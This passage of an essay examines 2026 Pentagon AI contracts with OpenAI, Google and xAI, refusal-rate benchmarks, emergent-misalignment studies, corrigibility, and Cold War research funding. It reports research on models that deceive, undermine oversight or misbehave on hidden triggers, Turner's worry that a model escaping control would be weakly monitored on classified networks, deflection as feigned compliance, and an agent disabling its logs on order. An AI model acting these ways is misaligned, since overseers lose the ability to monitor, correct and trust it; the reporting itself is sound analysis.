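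The clause could also take time away from safety research. The contract would have added safety staff if OpenAI hired new people for the work, but not if it moved existing researchers away from other projects. Looking for deception on a military network may be just as valuable as those projects, but approving surveillance queries or reducing refusals would be less valuable. The Pentagon appears to have wanted fewer refusals when it proposed the disputed language on "minimal refusal rates" that Biddle uncovered.

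There seems to be no public record of how many researchers have taken part, who they are, what they have found or whether OpenAI changed a model as a result. The released contract papers give more detail about the engineers. The February amendment allows them to work in "warfighting support settings," including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations in each region. Their job is to help government employees install and use the system, which is deployment work. The readable text that Biddle describes contains no similar description of the researchers' duties.

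The researchers may also have had little to observe at first. In early March, thezvi wrote that OpenAI's models were not yet ready for classified networks. According to Defense One, ChatGPT did not reach even the unclassified portal until August 31, after months of security testing. Neither the lack of published results by December nor the promise itself is strong evidence of whether the researchers have done anything.

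### OpenAI's replies to its critics

Critics' main legal complaint was that the limits depend on laws that are permissive and can change. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today," so later changes to those rules would not loosen the contract's limits. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that OpenAI's national security lead said the company had intended "lawful" to mean lawful at the time of signing. The essay also points out that the Pentagon can rewrite many of the relevant rules itself.

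The published text supports OpenAI's reply better for weapons than for surveillance. The contract cites the weapons directive by its date, January 25, 2023, so a lawyer could argue that this version continues to apply. It cites the surveillance laws by the years Congress passed them, 1947 and 1978, but people normally refer to a law that way even after it has been amended. thezvi reports that almost all the legal opinions published on this question rejected OpenAI's reading.

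Laperruque points out that the government sometimes interprets the law in secret, and freezing the law would not solve that problem. The executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking its data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, and no independent court has ruled on them. OpenAI could have a contract that requires lawful conduct and still not know what the Pentagon considers lawful.

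Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the deal in a personal capacity in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). He would rather the company worked on science, health care and education before anything to do with weapons or spying. But he thought critics focused too much on individual words, because in his view a contract matters mainly as a shared understanding of what the models may do. A commenter on the post asked whether Barak had read the full contract, and proposed letting an outside party or a large number of employees see it.

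The commenter's proposal is reasonable and would not require publishing military secrets, because OpenAI could let a few cleared outsiders compare the contract with its public claims. The company has instead offered assurance from its own staff and said that the Pentagon would convene a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and department officials, all of whom would represent either a supplier or the customer.

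Caitlin Kalinowski resigned over the deal in March. She supported a role for AI in national security but wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got," Michigan Public reported. OpenAI later stressed that she had run hardware and operations within its robotics division and was not a researcher, in a statement added to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026).

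### Google's dropped pledge

Google once had a stricter public rule than OpenAI's current one. In 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, Google published a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, as well as surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms." Google also withdrew from bidding on a $10 billion Pentagon contract that year. On February 4, 2025, it removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, co-wrote the announcement.

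Google removed the pledge five months before its first agreement with a $200 million ceiling and more than a year before its classified one. Google may have been preparing to compete for such contracts, but the dates do not prove it, and OpenAI had loosened its own rule a year earlier. The pledge covered what Google would build and sell, so removing it did not by itself move anyone on or off safety research.

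In late April 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." These networks handle work such as mission planning and weapons targeting, The Jerusalem Post noted. According to wording quoted by PYMNTS, the two sides agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. The agreement also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions.

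The phrase "should not" expresses an expectation, and legal experts said it does not bind the Pentagon, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI says it controls its own safeguards, while Google reportedly has to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, interpreted Google's obligation as requiring it to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Bullock also cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract is public, and that the undisclosed terms could undermine the company's assurances.

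The reports mention no exception for filters that block help with biological or chemical weapons, though the full agreement may contain one. The Pentagon would have few reasons to want those filters removed. But a promise to adjust filters on request gives a customer influence over the same kind of safeguard that prevents catastrophic misuse, and the engineers who maintain the filters would have to make the changes.

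Google has defended the agreement as ordinary national security work. It said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI developers and cloud companies supporting the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). In Axios's *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), a spokesperson said Google still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

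### A safety researcher's exit from Google

Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number grew to around 1,000, one DeepMind researcher told Nolan. Many colleagues did not know about the agreement, the researcher said, because Google had never announced it internally. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind's British staff began an effort in May to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI developer. Google did not back down this time, although it had over Maven in 2018.

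Alex Turner, an AI safety research scientist at DeepMind, was one of the employees who left. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes spending months trying to prevent the deal. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal under which Google's chief scientist would appoint a seven-seat body to review military contracts. The body could delay a deal by no more than ten days, but if executives overruled it, Google would have to tell its AI employees in a yearly report. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, who Turner says never evaluated it. Google signed the deal.

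Turner's resignation is the clearest case so far of a developer losing a safety researcher over a defense agreement. Turner reports being unable to do any more work once Google had signed, and left without taking a job at another developer. But the loss was small, because Turner had already been thinking of leaving and would probably have stayed only a few months longer without the deal. Turner knew of just one other person who had resigned over it, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also left later in the summer, but no public information links that decision to the Pentagon.

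Turner also argues that classified deployment could increase catastrophic risk. DeepMind would probably rely on monitoring a model's chain of thought to show that an advanced system was safe, which requires trained people who can read the reasoning and recognize deception. Google's staff could not see that reasoning on an isolated military network, and Turner doubts that the military would have its own specialists. A model that tried to escape control would then be weakly supervised and have access to powerful people and systems.

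Some of Turner's technical account is a guess, including the claim that the military runs Gemini on its own servers with no connection back to Google. But the gap in supervision is plausible, because Anthropic had a similar one. Turner doesn't think Google's engineers should read military secrets, and suggests that the military develop the expertise itself, with help from the government's AI testing center.

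OpenAI's cleared researchers could fill the same gap if they have access to the model's reasoning and time to read it. Turner's argument is therefore a good reason for every classified agreement to include a researcher clause that specifies what the researchers can see.

Some evidence also suggests that the Pentagon noticed when researchers spoke out. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March in which a former official said that Google employees' signatures on a brief supporting Anthropic had added to some officials' doubts about Google. They feared that the company might withdraw from military work again, though their doubts did not last long enough to prevent the deal. Such doubts give managers a commercial reason to discourage employees from signing, but Turner does not report that Google punished anyone who did.

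### xAI and the May 2026 agreements

xAI reached its classified agreement in February 2026, a few days before OpenAI. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, and much less is public about its terms than about the other two. Both xAI and OpenAI were also involved in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms that people control by voice. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions, which the company said its usage policy allowed.

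| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of classified agreement | February 27, 2026 | Late April 2026 | February 2026 |
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
| Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Contract limits, many tied to existing rules | The system "should not" do either without human oversight | Not public |
| Control of safety settings | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Google must help adjust them on request | Not public |
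| Safety researchers | Cleared researchers "in the loop" | Reports mention none | Not public |

The xAI and Google papers that The Intercept obtained have no section like OpenAI's "System Oversight," but this proves little because OpenAI's section appears in its classified amendment. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the equivalent documents from the other companies. Those companies' agreements could contain the same section, a weaker one or none.

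On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks. The companies were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection, a startup that had not yet released a model. The approval covered networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some of the companies were still settling their contracts and that the department did not disclose payments or start dates.

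Michael said that depending on any one partner was "irresponsible," obviously referring to Anthropic. Having several suppliers protects the military if one of them fails or leaves. It also weakens the bargaining position of a developer that wants conditions, since the Pentagon can give the work to a rival that asks for fewer. OpenAI had asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer, which would have reduced this pressure, but Google's reported terms suggest that the department did not hold every developer to them.

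In her July 6 letter, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether OpenAI's contract had changed since February, how xAI's earlier terms differed from the ones announced in May, and what tests the Pentagon ran to compare the accuracy of different companies' models. She criticized the department for measuring success by volume of use. In its announcement, the department had said that 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months.

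She asked for answers by July 20, and there seems to be no public reply. Her questions about safeguards covered surveillance, autonomous weapons and targeting accuracy. She did not ask who was monitoring the models for deception on the classified networks, or how many of the researchers OpenAI had promised had started work there.

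## Military demand for models that refuse less

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked OpenAI for special versions of its models that would rarely refuse requests. Contract amendment P00003, which Biddle obtained through The Intercept's lawsuit, lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates." The readable text gives no examples of requests the models should stop refusing.

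Some evidence suggests that OpenAI agreed to this. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon also told The Intercept that the clause was in the final agreement.

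Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard that answer. Days after that, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, without giving a date. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That statement does not rule out an earlier contract containing it, but OpenAI says it "has never agreed" to such language.

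OpenAI's account is plausible, since a records office could have sent out the wrong file. The government could settle the matter by releasing the signed page, but as of early December 2026 there seems to be no public copy. The matching section of the February 27 amendment doesn't help because of its redactions.

In both accounts, the Pentagon wanted the clause, so the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for but poor evidence of what OpenAI built. Khlaaf told Biddle that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards." It could also mean a model that stops refusing ordinary military questions, which would be much less alarming.

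### How a model learns to refuse

A language model trained only to predict text does not refuse requests consistently. Developers teach it to refuse in later training. They train it on sample requests paired with good answers, and when a request is dangerous, the good answer is a refusal. They also score answers the model generates and adjust it toward those that score well.

The model learns a general tendency from these examples and applies it to new requests, so it makes mistakes on borderline ones. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that some models declined questions about when troops may fire. Terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger the refusals, although the questions were about rules that limit the use of force.

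A developer can fairly easily change the classifiers around a model for one customer, but has to train a different version to change how the model itself behaves. That is one reason a buyer might want a separate "mission model."

Military users get more wrongful refusals than most people. For example, a bomb disposal officer may need to know how insurgents wire a certain kind of roadside bomb. A public chatbot can't tell the officer from a stranger asking the same question, so refusing both might be the right policy for the public, even though the officer should get an answer.

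### How often models decline military questions

EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes language models for the military, has published the most direct measurements of refusals. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans had written without AI help. The main question writer had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. Another model classified the replies, counting a reply as a deflection if it changed the subject or gave only a generic answer. A blank reply probably meant that an outside filter had blocked the output.

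| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused far more often than the Anthropic, Google and xAI models in the table. If the Pentagon's own tests gave similar results, it had a practical reason to raise refusals with OpenAI in particular. It may have raised them with the other companies too, but the government has not released their classified agreements.

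EdgeRunner told the veterans to write realistic, common questions that an AI model might consider unsafe, so the set leaves out the supply forms and meeting summaries that probably make up much of the department's use. GPT-5.2's 95% refusal rate therefore does not apply to soldiers' requests in general. EdgeRunner also sells an alternative to the models it tested.

The rates also depend on the wording of the questions and the settings of the model. Gemini 3 Flash refused 54.6% of the veterans' questions, but 33.0% of the 1,500 variations that EdgeRunner had AI models write. One version of xAI's Grok 4.1 refused 41.6% of the original questions when it answered immediately and 83.3% when it reasoned first. EdgeRunner had trained one of its own models on military material, but this alone did not raise the share of questions the model answered, which was 3.0%, the same as for the OpenAI model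 it was based on.

Johns and colleagues got a very different result when they gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. No model declined more than 1.7% of them, or about nine questions. One of the test questions is about the limits on an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions.

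Choosing the correct rule from three options, as the multiple-choice test required, is much less sensitive than explaining how a bomb works, and the researchers had reviewed the questions by hand to keep violence out. The two tests also rank models differently. DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions in EdgeRunner's test, but in the multiple-choice test it declined questions in nine of the twelve categories. Some of those refusals may have been formatting errors, because Johns and colleagues counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal.

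Johns and colleagues argue that rare refusals can still matter because they tend to occur on serious subjects, such as when to fire or how to treat detainees. But wrong answers were a bigger problem in their results. Every model chose a wrong answer more often than it declined to choose, and average scores ranged from 81.1% for the worst models to 95.4% for the best. An officer can see when a model has refused and look up the rule, but has no such warning when the model gives a confident wrong answer about detainees.

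### What a refusal rate leaves out

EdgeRunner's questions came from people with legitimate reasons for asking, and the multiple-choice test counted every refusal as a failure. Neither test included requests that a model should refuse. A buyer needs tests that include both requests a model should answer and requests it should refuse.

Suppose a military office sends 1,000 requests, of which 990 are proper and 10 are abusive. An abusive request might come from an employee who wants to track a former spouse, or from someone using a stolen login to get help with a weapon.

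| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper requests refused, of 990 | 99 (10%) | About 10 (1%) | About 10 (1%) |
| Abusive requests refused, of 10 | 9 (90%) | 4 (40%) | 9 (90%) |
| Overall refusal rate | 10.8% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Abusive requests answered | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Model B has a much lower refusal rate than Model A, but it answers six abusive requests for every one that Model A answers. The overall rate hides this because 99% of the requests are proper.

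B might still be the better choice. It answers about 89 proper requests that A refuses and five additional abusive ones, a ratio of about 18 to one. A commander might accept that if the abuse were snooping in personnel files. But if one of the five is for usable help with a nerve agent, no number of answered supply questions would make up for it.

Model C is at least as good as B in every way that matters to the user and the public, yet a buyer who asks for "minimal refusal rates" would rank it below B. C is also harder to build, because a developer can turn A into B by making it more willing to answer requests of every kind, but to build C it has to teach the model to distinguish abuse from proper use. That requires test questions covering both, and people who understand how weapons and surveillance work. Some of that work would be catastrophe-relevant research, because the model has to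 recognize a request for a mass-casualty weapon even when a cleared user makes it.

The contract's wording affects which research the developer has reason to do. If the Pentagon set separate targets for proper and abusive requests, it would be asking for C, but its proposed definition of "Mission Models" includes only one quantity.

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that specialized training should bring military models to "zero refusals," but they also say that a model must answer soldiers' legitimate requests. Those goals conflict unless something else screens out illegitimate ones first. EdgeRunner's earlier paper, *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), commits the company to models that follow the laws of armed conflict. A model that never refuses cannot follow those laws if its user orders a plan for an unlawful attack.

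### Whether training for compliance changes anything else

Teaching a model to comply could also change its behavior in situations that have nothing to do with refusals. This concern comes from an experiment published in 2025, in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterward, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including statements that it was willing to kill people or wanted to take over the world. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment."

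Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the size of the effect depended on the questions. On eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned.

The insecure-code experiment is only indirect evidence about compliance, because writing flawed code for someone who did not ask for flaws is closer to betraying a user than to obeying one. Betley and colleagues also trained models to accept harmful requests, and these behaved differently from the models trained on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) makes a related comparison using a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer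 every request, including harmful ones. The model scored 7% for misalignment on 44 questions. Its bad answers were confined to a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable person, and it was not malicious in general.

This is fairly good evidence that a developer can build a model that rarely refuses without making it hostile to people. Suggesting suicide to someone in distress is still a terrible failure, and some military users are vulnerable too.

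A low-refusal model may also be a riskier starting point for further training. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, one with safety training and a helpful-only one without it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and a grader rewards some of them, and rewarded bad advice or insecure code. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o directly on bad answers, safety training made no meaningful difference, so the result may depend on the training method.

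Researchers also tested models that had learned to exploit flaws in the grading of real coding tasks. These models became more likely to deceive people and undermine oversight, though they did not become broadly malicious. A military customer that retrains a model against its own benchmarks could accidentally cause the same problem if the benchmarks have loopholes, and a test that counts only refusals would not detect it.

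#### Lower refusals can spread

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) reduced the refusals of two small open models on one subject and measured how refusals changed on others. The results varied a lot by subject. In the Mistral model, the refusal score on cybersecurity requests fell from 67 to 6, as intended. The score for a general category they called safety also fell, from 94 to 64, while the score for biased requests hardly changed.

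When researchers reduced refusals in the safety category, the models' refusal scores also fell from 67 to 10 for cybersecurity and from 96.5 to 39.5 for bias. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals. The scores show that the models became more compliant in areas where nobody wanted it, but don't indicate that the models became malicious.

For a defense model such as Claude Gov, the more immediate risk is that compliance will spread from one subject to another, for instance from artillery to pathogens. Mushtaq and colleagues recovered most of the lost refusals by including examples of proper refusals from the other subjects in the training. In the Mistral model, the cybersecurity score returned to 69.5, but the bias score reached only 56.5. Both models had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than frontier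 models have, so the size of the effect may differ in frontier models.

A military developer also can't solve the problem just by checking that its training examples are proper. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on answers that were acceptable in one setting, then tested them in a setting where similar answers would be wrong. One training set contained factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs and soldiers fighting. After training on it, the models gave more bad answers to questions about people's physical safety. The rate rose from 6.3% to 17.0% in one model and from 20.9% to 27.2% in another.

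General tests of alignment barely detected the change. In a parallel experiment on privacy, adding general safety examples to the training did not reliably help, even at four times the amount of the original material, but adding examples from the affected subject did. A developer that trains a model on combat would therefore need to guess on which civilian subjects the model's behavior might worsen, and test those separately. This is ordinary, affordable safety work, but nobody has a reason to do it under a contract that measures only military tasks.

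#### How common emergent misalignment is

Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defense ministry could fine-tune a model to avoid excessive refusals and end up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. Their experiments used insecure code and bad medical advice and did not test training for fewer refusals, so the warning goes further than their evidence.

Their results on how often the effect occurs are more useful. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised the rate of deception by 23.1 percentage points. They also trained 12 open models twice each, and only two became misaligned both times. They asked one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, to finish a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it said it would "end the friendship," and after training on insecure code, it said it would "track them down and confront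 them with a gun."

Both of the consistently affected open models had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were more susceptible overall. This is a concern for frontier developers, whose models are probably among the largest. However, the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the new skill. Developers would have to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop, and the Pentagon wants models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for that.

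Testing is also difficult because a single misalignment score has much the same weakness as a single refusal rate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight open models on thirteen training datasets, found that models with almost the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

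Some remedies may only hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common interventions, emergent misalignment can still appear when the context contains a trigger. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on a mix of insecure code and examples of good behavior, then asked them questions both plainly and inside templates that looked like programming work. If the same thing can happen with military training, a model might pass a test in ordinary English but misbehave when a request looks like an operations order. Nobody seems to have published a test of this possibility.

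### The case for a model that defers

Some people who worry about losing control of AI would welcome a model that refuses less. They fear a system that overrides people based on its own judgment, and they see a model that declines orders it disapproves of as a small case of this. Developers can't yet verify that a model has good values, so it seems safer to make it defer to people who are accountable for the results and can correct it. Researchers call a system that accepts correction "corrigible."

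The argument for models that refuse less is strong in the military. A commander can't plan an operation around a model that might refuse partway through, and the models are not good judges of military law. Results from Johns and colleagues imply that they choose the wrong rule in at least one of every 35 multiple-choice questions. If so, they would also misjudge some lawful orders as unlawful.

Deference can mean either obedience or corrigibility, and the two are easy to confuse. A corrigible model lets its overseers inspect it, change it and shut it down, whether or not it follows their other requests. A model's refusal rate therefore gives almost no information about its corrigibility. A model might refuse to plan a strike but shut down immediately when told to, or answer every question for a year and then resist being replaced.

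An open refusal also leaves people in control, because they know the work is not done and can do it themselves or give it to another system. When a model pretends to comply, they lose that knowledge. EdgeRunner's deflections are a mild example, because a customer who counted only outright refusals would record a vague, useless reply as an answer. The Chinese model MiniMax M2 deflected 21.3% of the veterans' questions. A developer under pressure to reduce refusals could get a better score by turning more of them into deflections, which would leave its customer worse informed.

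Obeying an authorized user conflicts with preventing catastrophe when that user is the source of the danger. An insider with a clearance, or a spy with the insider's password, could ask for help with a biological weapon. A model that defers to whoever is logged in would help either one. The department as a whole would not want this, so the model would fail its real overseers by obeying the user.

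Obedience and corrigibility also conflict when an order weakens oversight. An officer in a hurry might tell an agent to switch off the logs that slow it down. An obedient agent would do it, and the people responsible for the agent could no longer see what it was doing. A corrigible agent should refuse, or at least ask someone with the authority to approve the change.

The hardest case is an unlawful order from the top. American service members have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Governments have usually needed many people to cooperate in large crimes, and some of those people may refuse. If models did more of the work and never refused, fewer people would be able to refuse. Giving models a broad right to judge their commanders would also be dangerous, especially if their judgment is poor. These risks are a reason to give models a short list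 of fixed refusals rather than have them debate every order.

A single contract could require few refusals on lawful military tasks, near-certain refusal to help with mass-casualty weapons, and separate tests of whether the model stops on command and does not interfere with its monitoring. OpenAI says it controls the safeguards on its classified models, which would let it keep these requirements whatever the Pentagon prefers. The readable part of the Pentagon's proposed definition covers only the refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove.

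## How earlier military funding changed research fields

The AI contracts are recent, and so much else changed in the same years that it is hard to tell what they caused. Older cases help because historians know how they turned out. During the Cold War, the US military paid for much of the country's physics and computer science, and researchers have argued about the effects for decades.

### The dispute over Cold War physics

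In 1987 the historian Paul Forman argued that military money had turned American physicists away from fundamental questions and toward techniques and devices useful for national security. The physicists thought they were choosing their own research. Forman called this "the illusion of autonomy" and said physicists were "far more used by rather than using American society," as quoted by Wang in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*.

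Forman relied heavily on numbers, tracking the membership of the American Physical Society, the papers at its meetings and above all the funding, according to Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT. Funding for basic physics, meaning open-ended research not meant to produce a particular device, grew 25-fold in the 15 years that began just before World War II. In 1949, defense-related agencies provided 96% of the money for basic academic physics. Congress created the civilian National Science Foundation the next year, which could have given physicists an alternative, but by 1954 the defense-related share had risen to 98%.

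The historian Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, replied in 1990 that the money had enlarged physics and produced "a diversification" of it. He denied that there had been a purer physics for the military to displace. Part of his evidence was that quantum electronics and microelectronics flourished, as Forman would expect, but so did particle physics, which had much less direct military use. Kevles also noted that physicists advised the government on weapons and, from 1951, had access to the White House through a Science Advisory Committee. He thought most were content with this arrangement, especially once the Korean War had begun.

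Forman's funding figures are less damning than they look because they include the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for nuclear weapons but also dominated the funding of particle accelerators by the mid-1950s. The Office of Naval Research, another major patron, spent half its research money on nonmilitary work, mostly at universities, according to Physics Today. Physicists could therefore take defense money for research with no obvious use in war.

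In 1957, Stanford asked three federal agencies for a two-mile electron accelerator, at an estimated cost of $78 million to build and $14 million a year to run. Wang found that the proposal justified the expense almost entirely by the accelerator's value to particle physics. The Stanford group privately hoped that the Navy would pay, because the Navy gave universities more freedom than the Atomic Energy Commission did. President Eisenhower asked Congress for $100 million for the project in 1959.

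This partly supports Kevles. The physicists may have wanted the accelerator for its own sake, but the Atomic Energy Commission justified such machines to Congress as a way to show that American science was ahead of Soviet science. If the government had thought another field would impress the world more, the physicists might have received nothing, even though their reasons would have been just as good.

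Forman could also be right that the field changed direction while Kevles is right that fundamental physics had more money than ever. Suppose that fundamental questions took 80% of physics funding before the war and 40% afterward. With 25 times as much money in total, funding for fundamental questions would still have grown 12.5-fold.

Historians can't settle what physicists would have done without the military. When 98% of the funding comes from one kind of source, there are hardly any physicists with other funding to compare with. Even a clear case of military influence can be interpreted in two ways. Physics Today describes an argument by the historian Benjamin Wilson that nonlinear optics, a field of laser physics, grew out of plans in the early 1960s to shoot down missiles with lasers. The field's founders moved easily between secret studies for defense contractors and open research at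 universities. Forman could cite this as a weapons project setting the agenda for physics, while Kevles could cite it as a new branch of physics that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

The dispute is a reason to treat the sense of freedom among researchers at AI developers as weak evidence about what shaped their work, because they can choose freely and still be limited to projects their employer will fund.

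### The Mansfield Amendment and AI research

The early history of AI is a better test, because the terms of military funding changed while the amount going to the leading universities stayed about the same.

ARPA, as DARPA was then called, began funding AI on a large scale after it set up a computing office in 1962. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how ARPA concentrated the money at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. The office's first director, J.C.R. Licklider, justified AI as the key to better military command systems, but defined AI broadly enough to include proving theorems and understanding language. One project at MIT devoted about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget to AI "with few specific objectives." For the first 10 to 15 years, leading researchers could regard their work as "essentially unfettered" by immediate applications.

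Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, during the Vietnam War, when many Americans were worried about the military's influence on universities. The amendment limited the Pentagon to basic research with "direct and apparent" usefulness for specific military functions. The Pentagon quickly cut some of its support for basic research. Funding for AI at the three universities hardly fell, but ARPA's managers now had to justify it by its immediate military value. They asked researchers for more interim reports and more tangible results, and the researchers felt constrained.

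A law meant to reduce the military's hold on academic science tied the remaining defense funding more closely to military needs. Universities that kept their grants had to do work that was easier to justify to military officials.

The amendment was only one of several pressures. In the same year, Lawrence Roberts became director of the computing office and gave AI its own budget line, which alone would have attracted more scrutiny. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a skeptical review of AI for his country's research council. It led the Pentagon to set up its own panel, which raised some of the same doubts. DARPA then moved money out of robotics and toward "mission-oriented direct research," which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, where a team had built a robot called Shakey. This history is good evidence that new funding terms can change research even when the amount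 of money barely changes, but it is much weaker evidence about how much of the change came from the amendment.

DARPA's speech recognition program shows how the demand for results could affect research funding. Roberts started the program in 1971 with $3 million a year for five years and planned to continue it for another five. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had worked out the details of the tests in advance, so the researchers and DARPA's managers disagreed about whether the program had succeeded, and DARPA canceled the second five years.

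Military demand for applications later brought a lot of new money. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. Its three showpiece projects were an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. About 60% of the money went to industry.

| Federal funding for AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
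|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $44.1 million | $86 million |
| Applied research | $61.5 million | $188 million |
| Total | $105.6 million | $274 million |
| Basic research as a share of the total | 42% | 31% |
| Pentagon's share of basic research | 73% | 59% |

Funding for basic research nearly doubled in four years, while its share of the total fell by a quarter. Forman and Kevles could both cite this pattern as support for their views. Unlike the physics figures, the last row also shows that civilian agencies paid for much of the growth in basic research. Their contribution rose from $12 million to $35 million, while DARPA's rose from $21.6 million to $44 million and then dropped to $36 million. The National Research Council warns that the labels "basic" and "applied" were somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence, but researchers at the time also noticed that DARPA had changed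 how it funded them.

### Whether defense research replaces private research

Economists have studied whether companies spend more or less of their own money on research when the government pays for more research in their industry. This question is narrower, and they can answer it with more confidence.

Government contracts could plausibly reduce or increase a company's own research spending. A company might let the government pay for a project it had already planned and spend the savings elsewhere. Government projects might also draw scarce researchers away from other work. But a contract can also pay for a laboratory or for training a team that the company then uses for its own products, which makes further research cheaper.

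A simple comparison of industries can't show whether public research spending increases private research, because governments choose where to spend. If they favor industries that are already growing, private research will rise along with public research even if the public money has no effect. If they favor industries in trouble, funding that helps could appear to do nothing.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, used defense spending to get around this problem. They had data on industries in many of the OECD's member countries, which are mostly rich, and on individual companies in France. Their method works roughly like this:

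1. A country's total spending on defense research rises or falls largely for political and military reasons. It rose sharply after 2001, for example.
2. Some industries depend on that spending much more than others. A military buildup brings far more research money to aircraft makers than to furniture makers.
3. The economists could therefore predict how much defense research each industry would receive from the national trend, without using anything about how well the industry was doing at the time.
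4. They then checked whether companies' own research spending rose where the predicted defense money rose.

One paper found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led, on average, to 5% to 6% more privately funded research in the same industry or company. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, reported an estimate of 4.3% from an earlier version of the paper. Both versions found that public money adds to private research.

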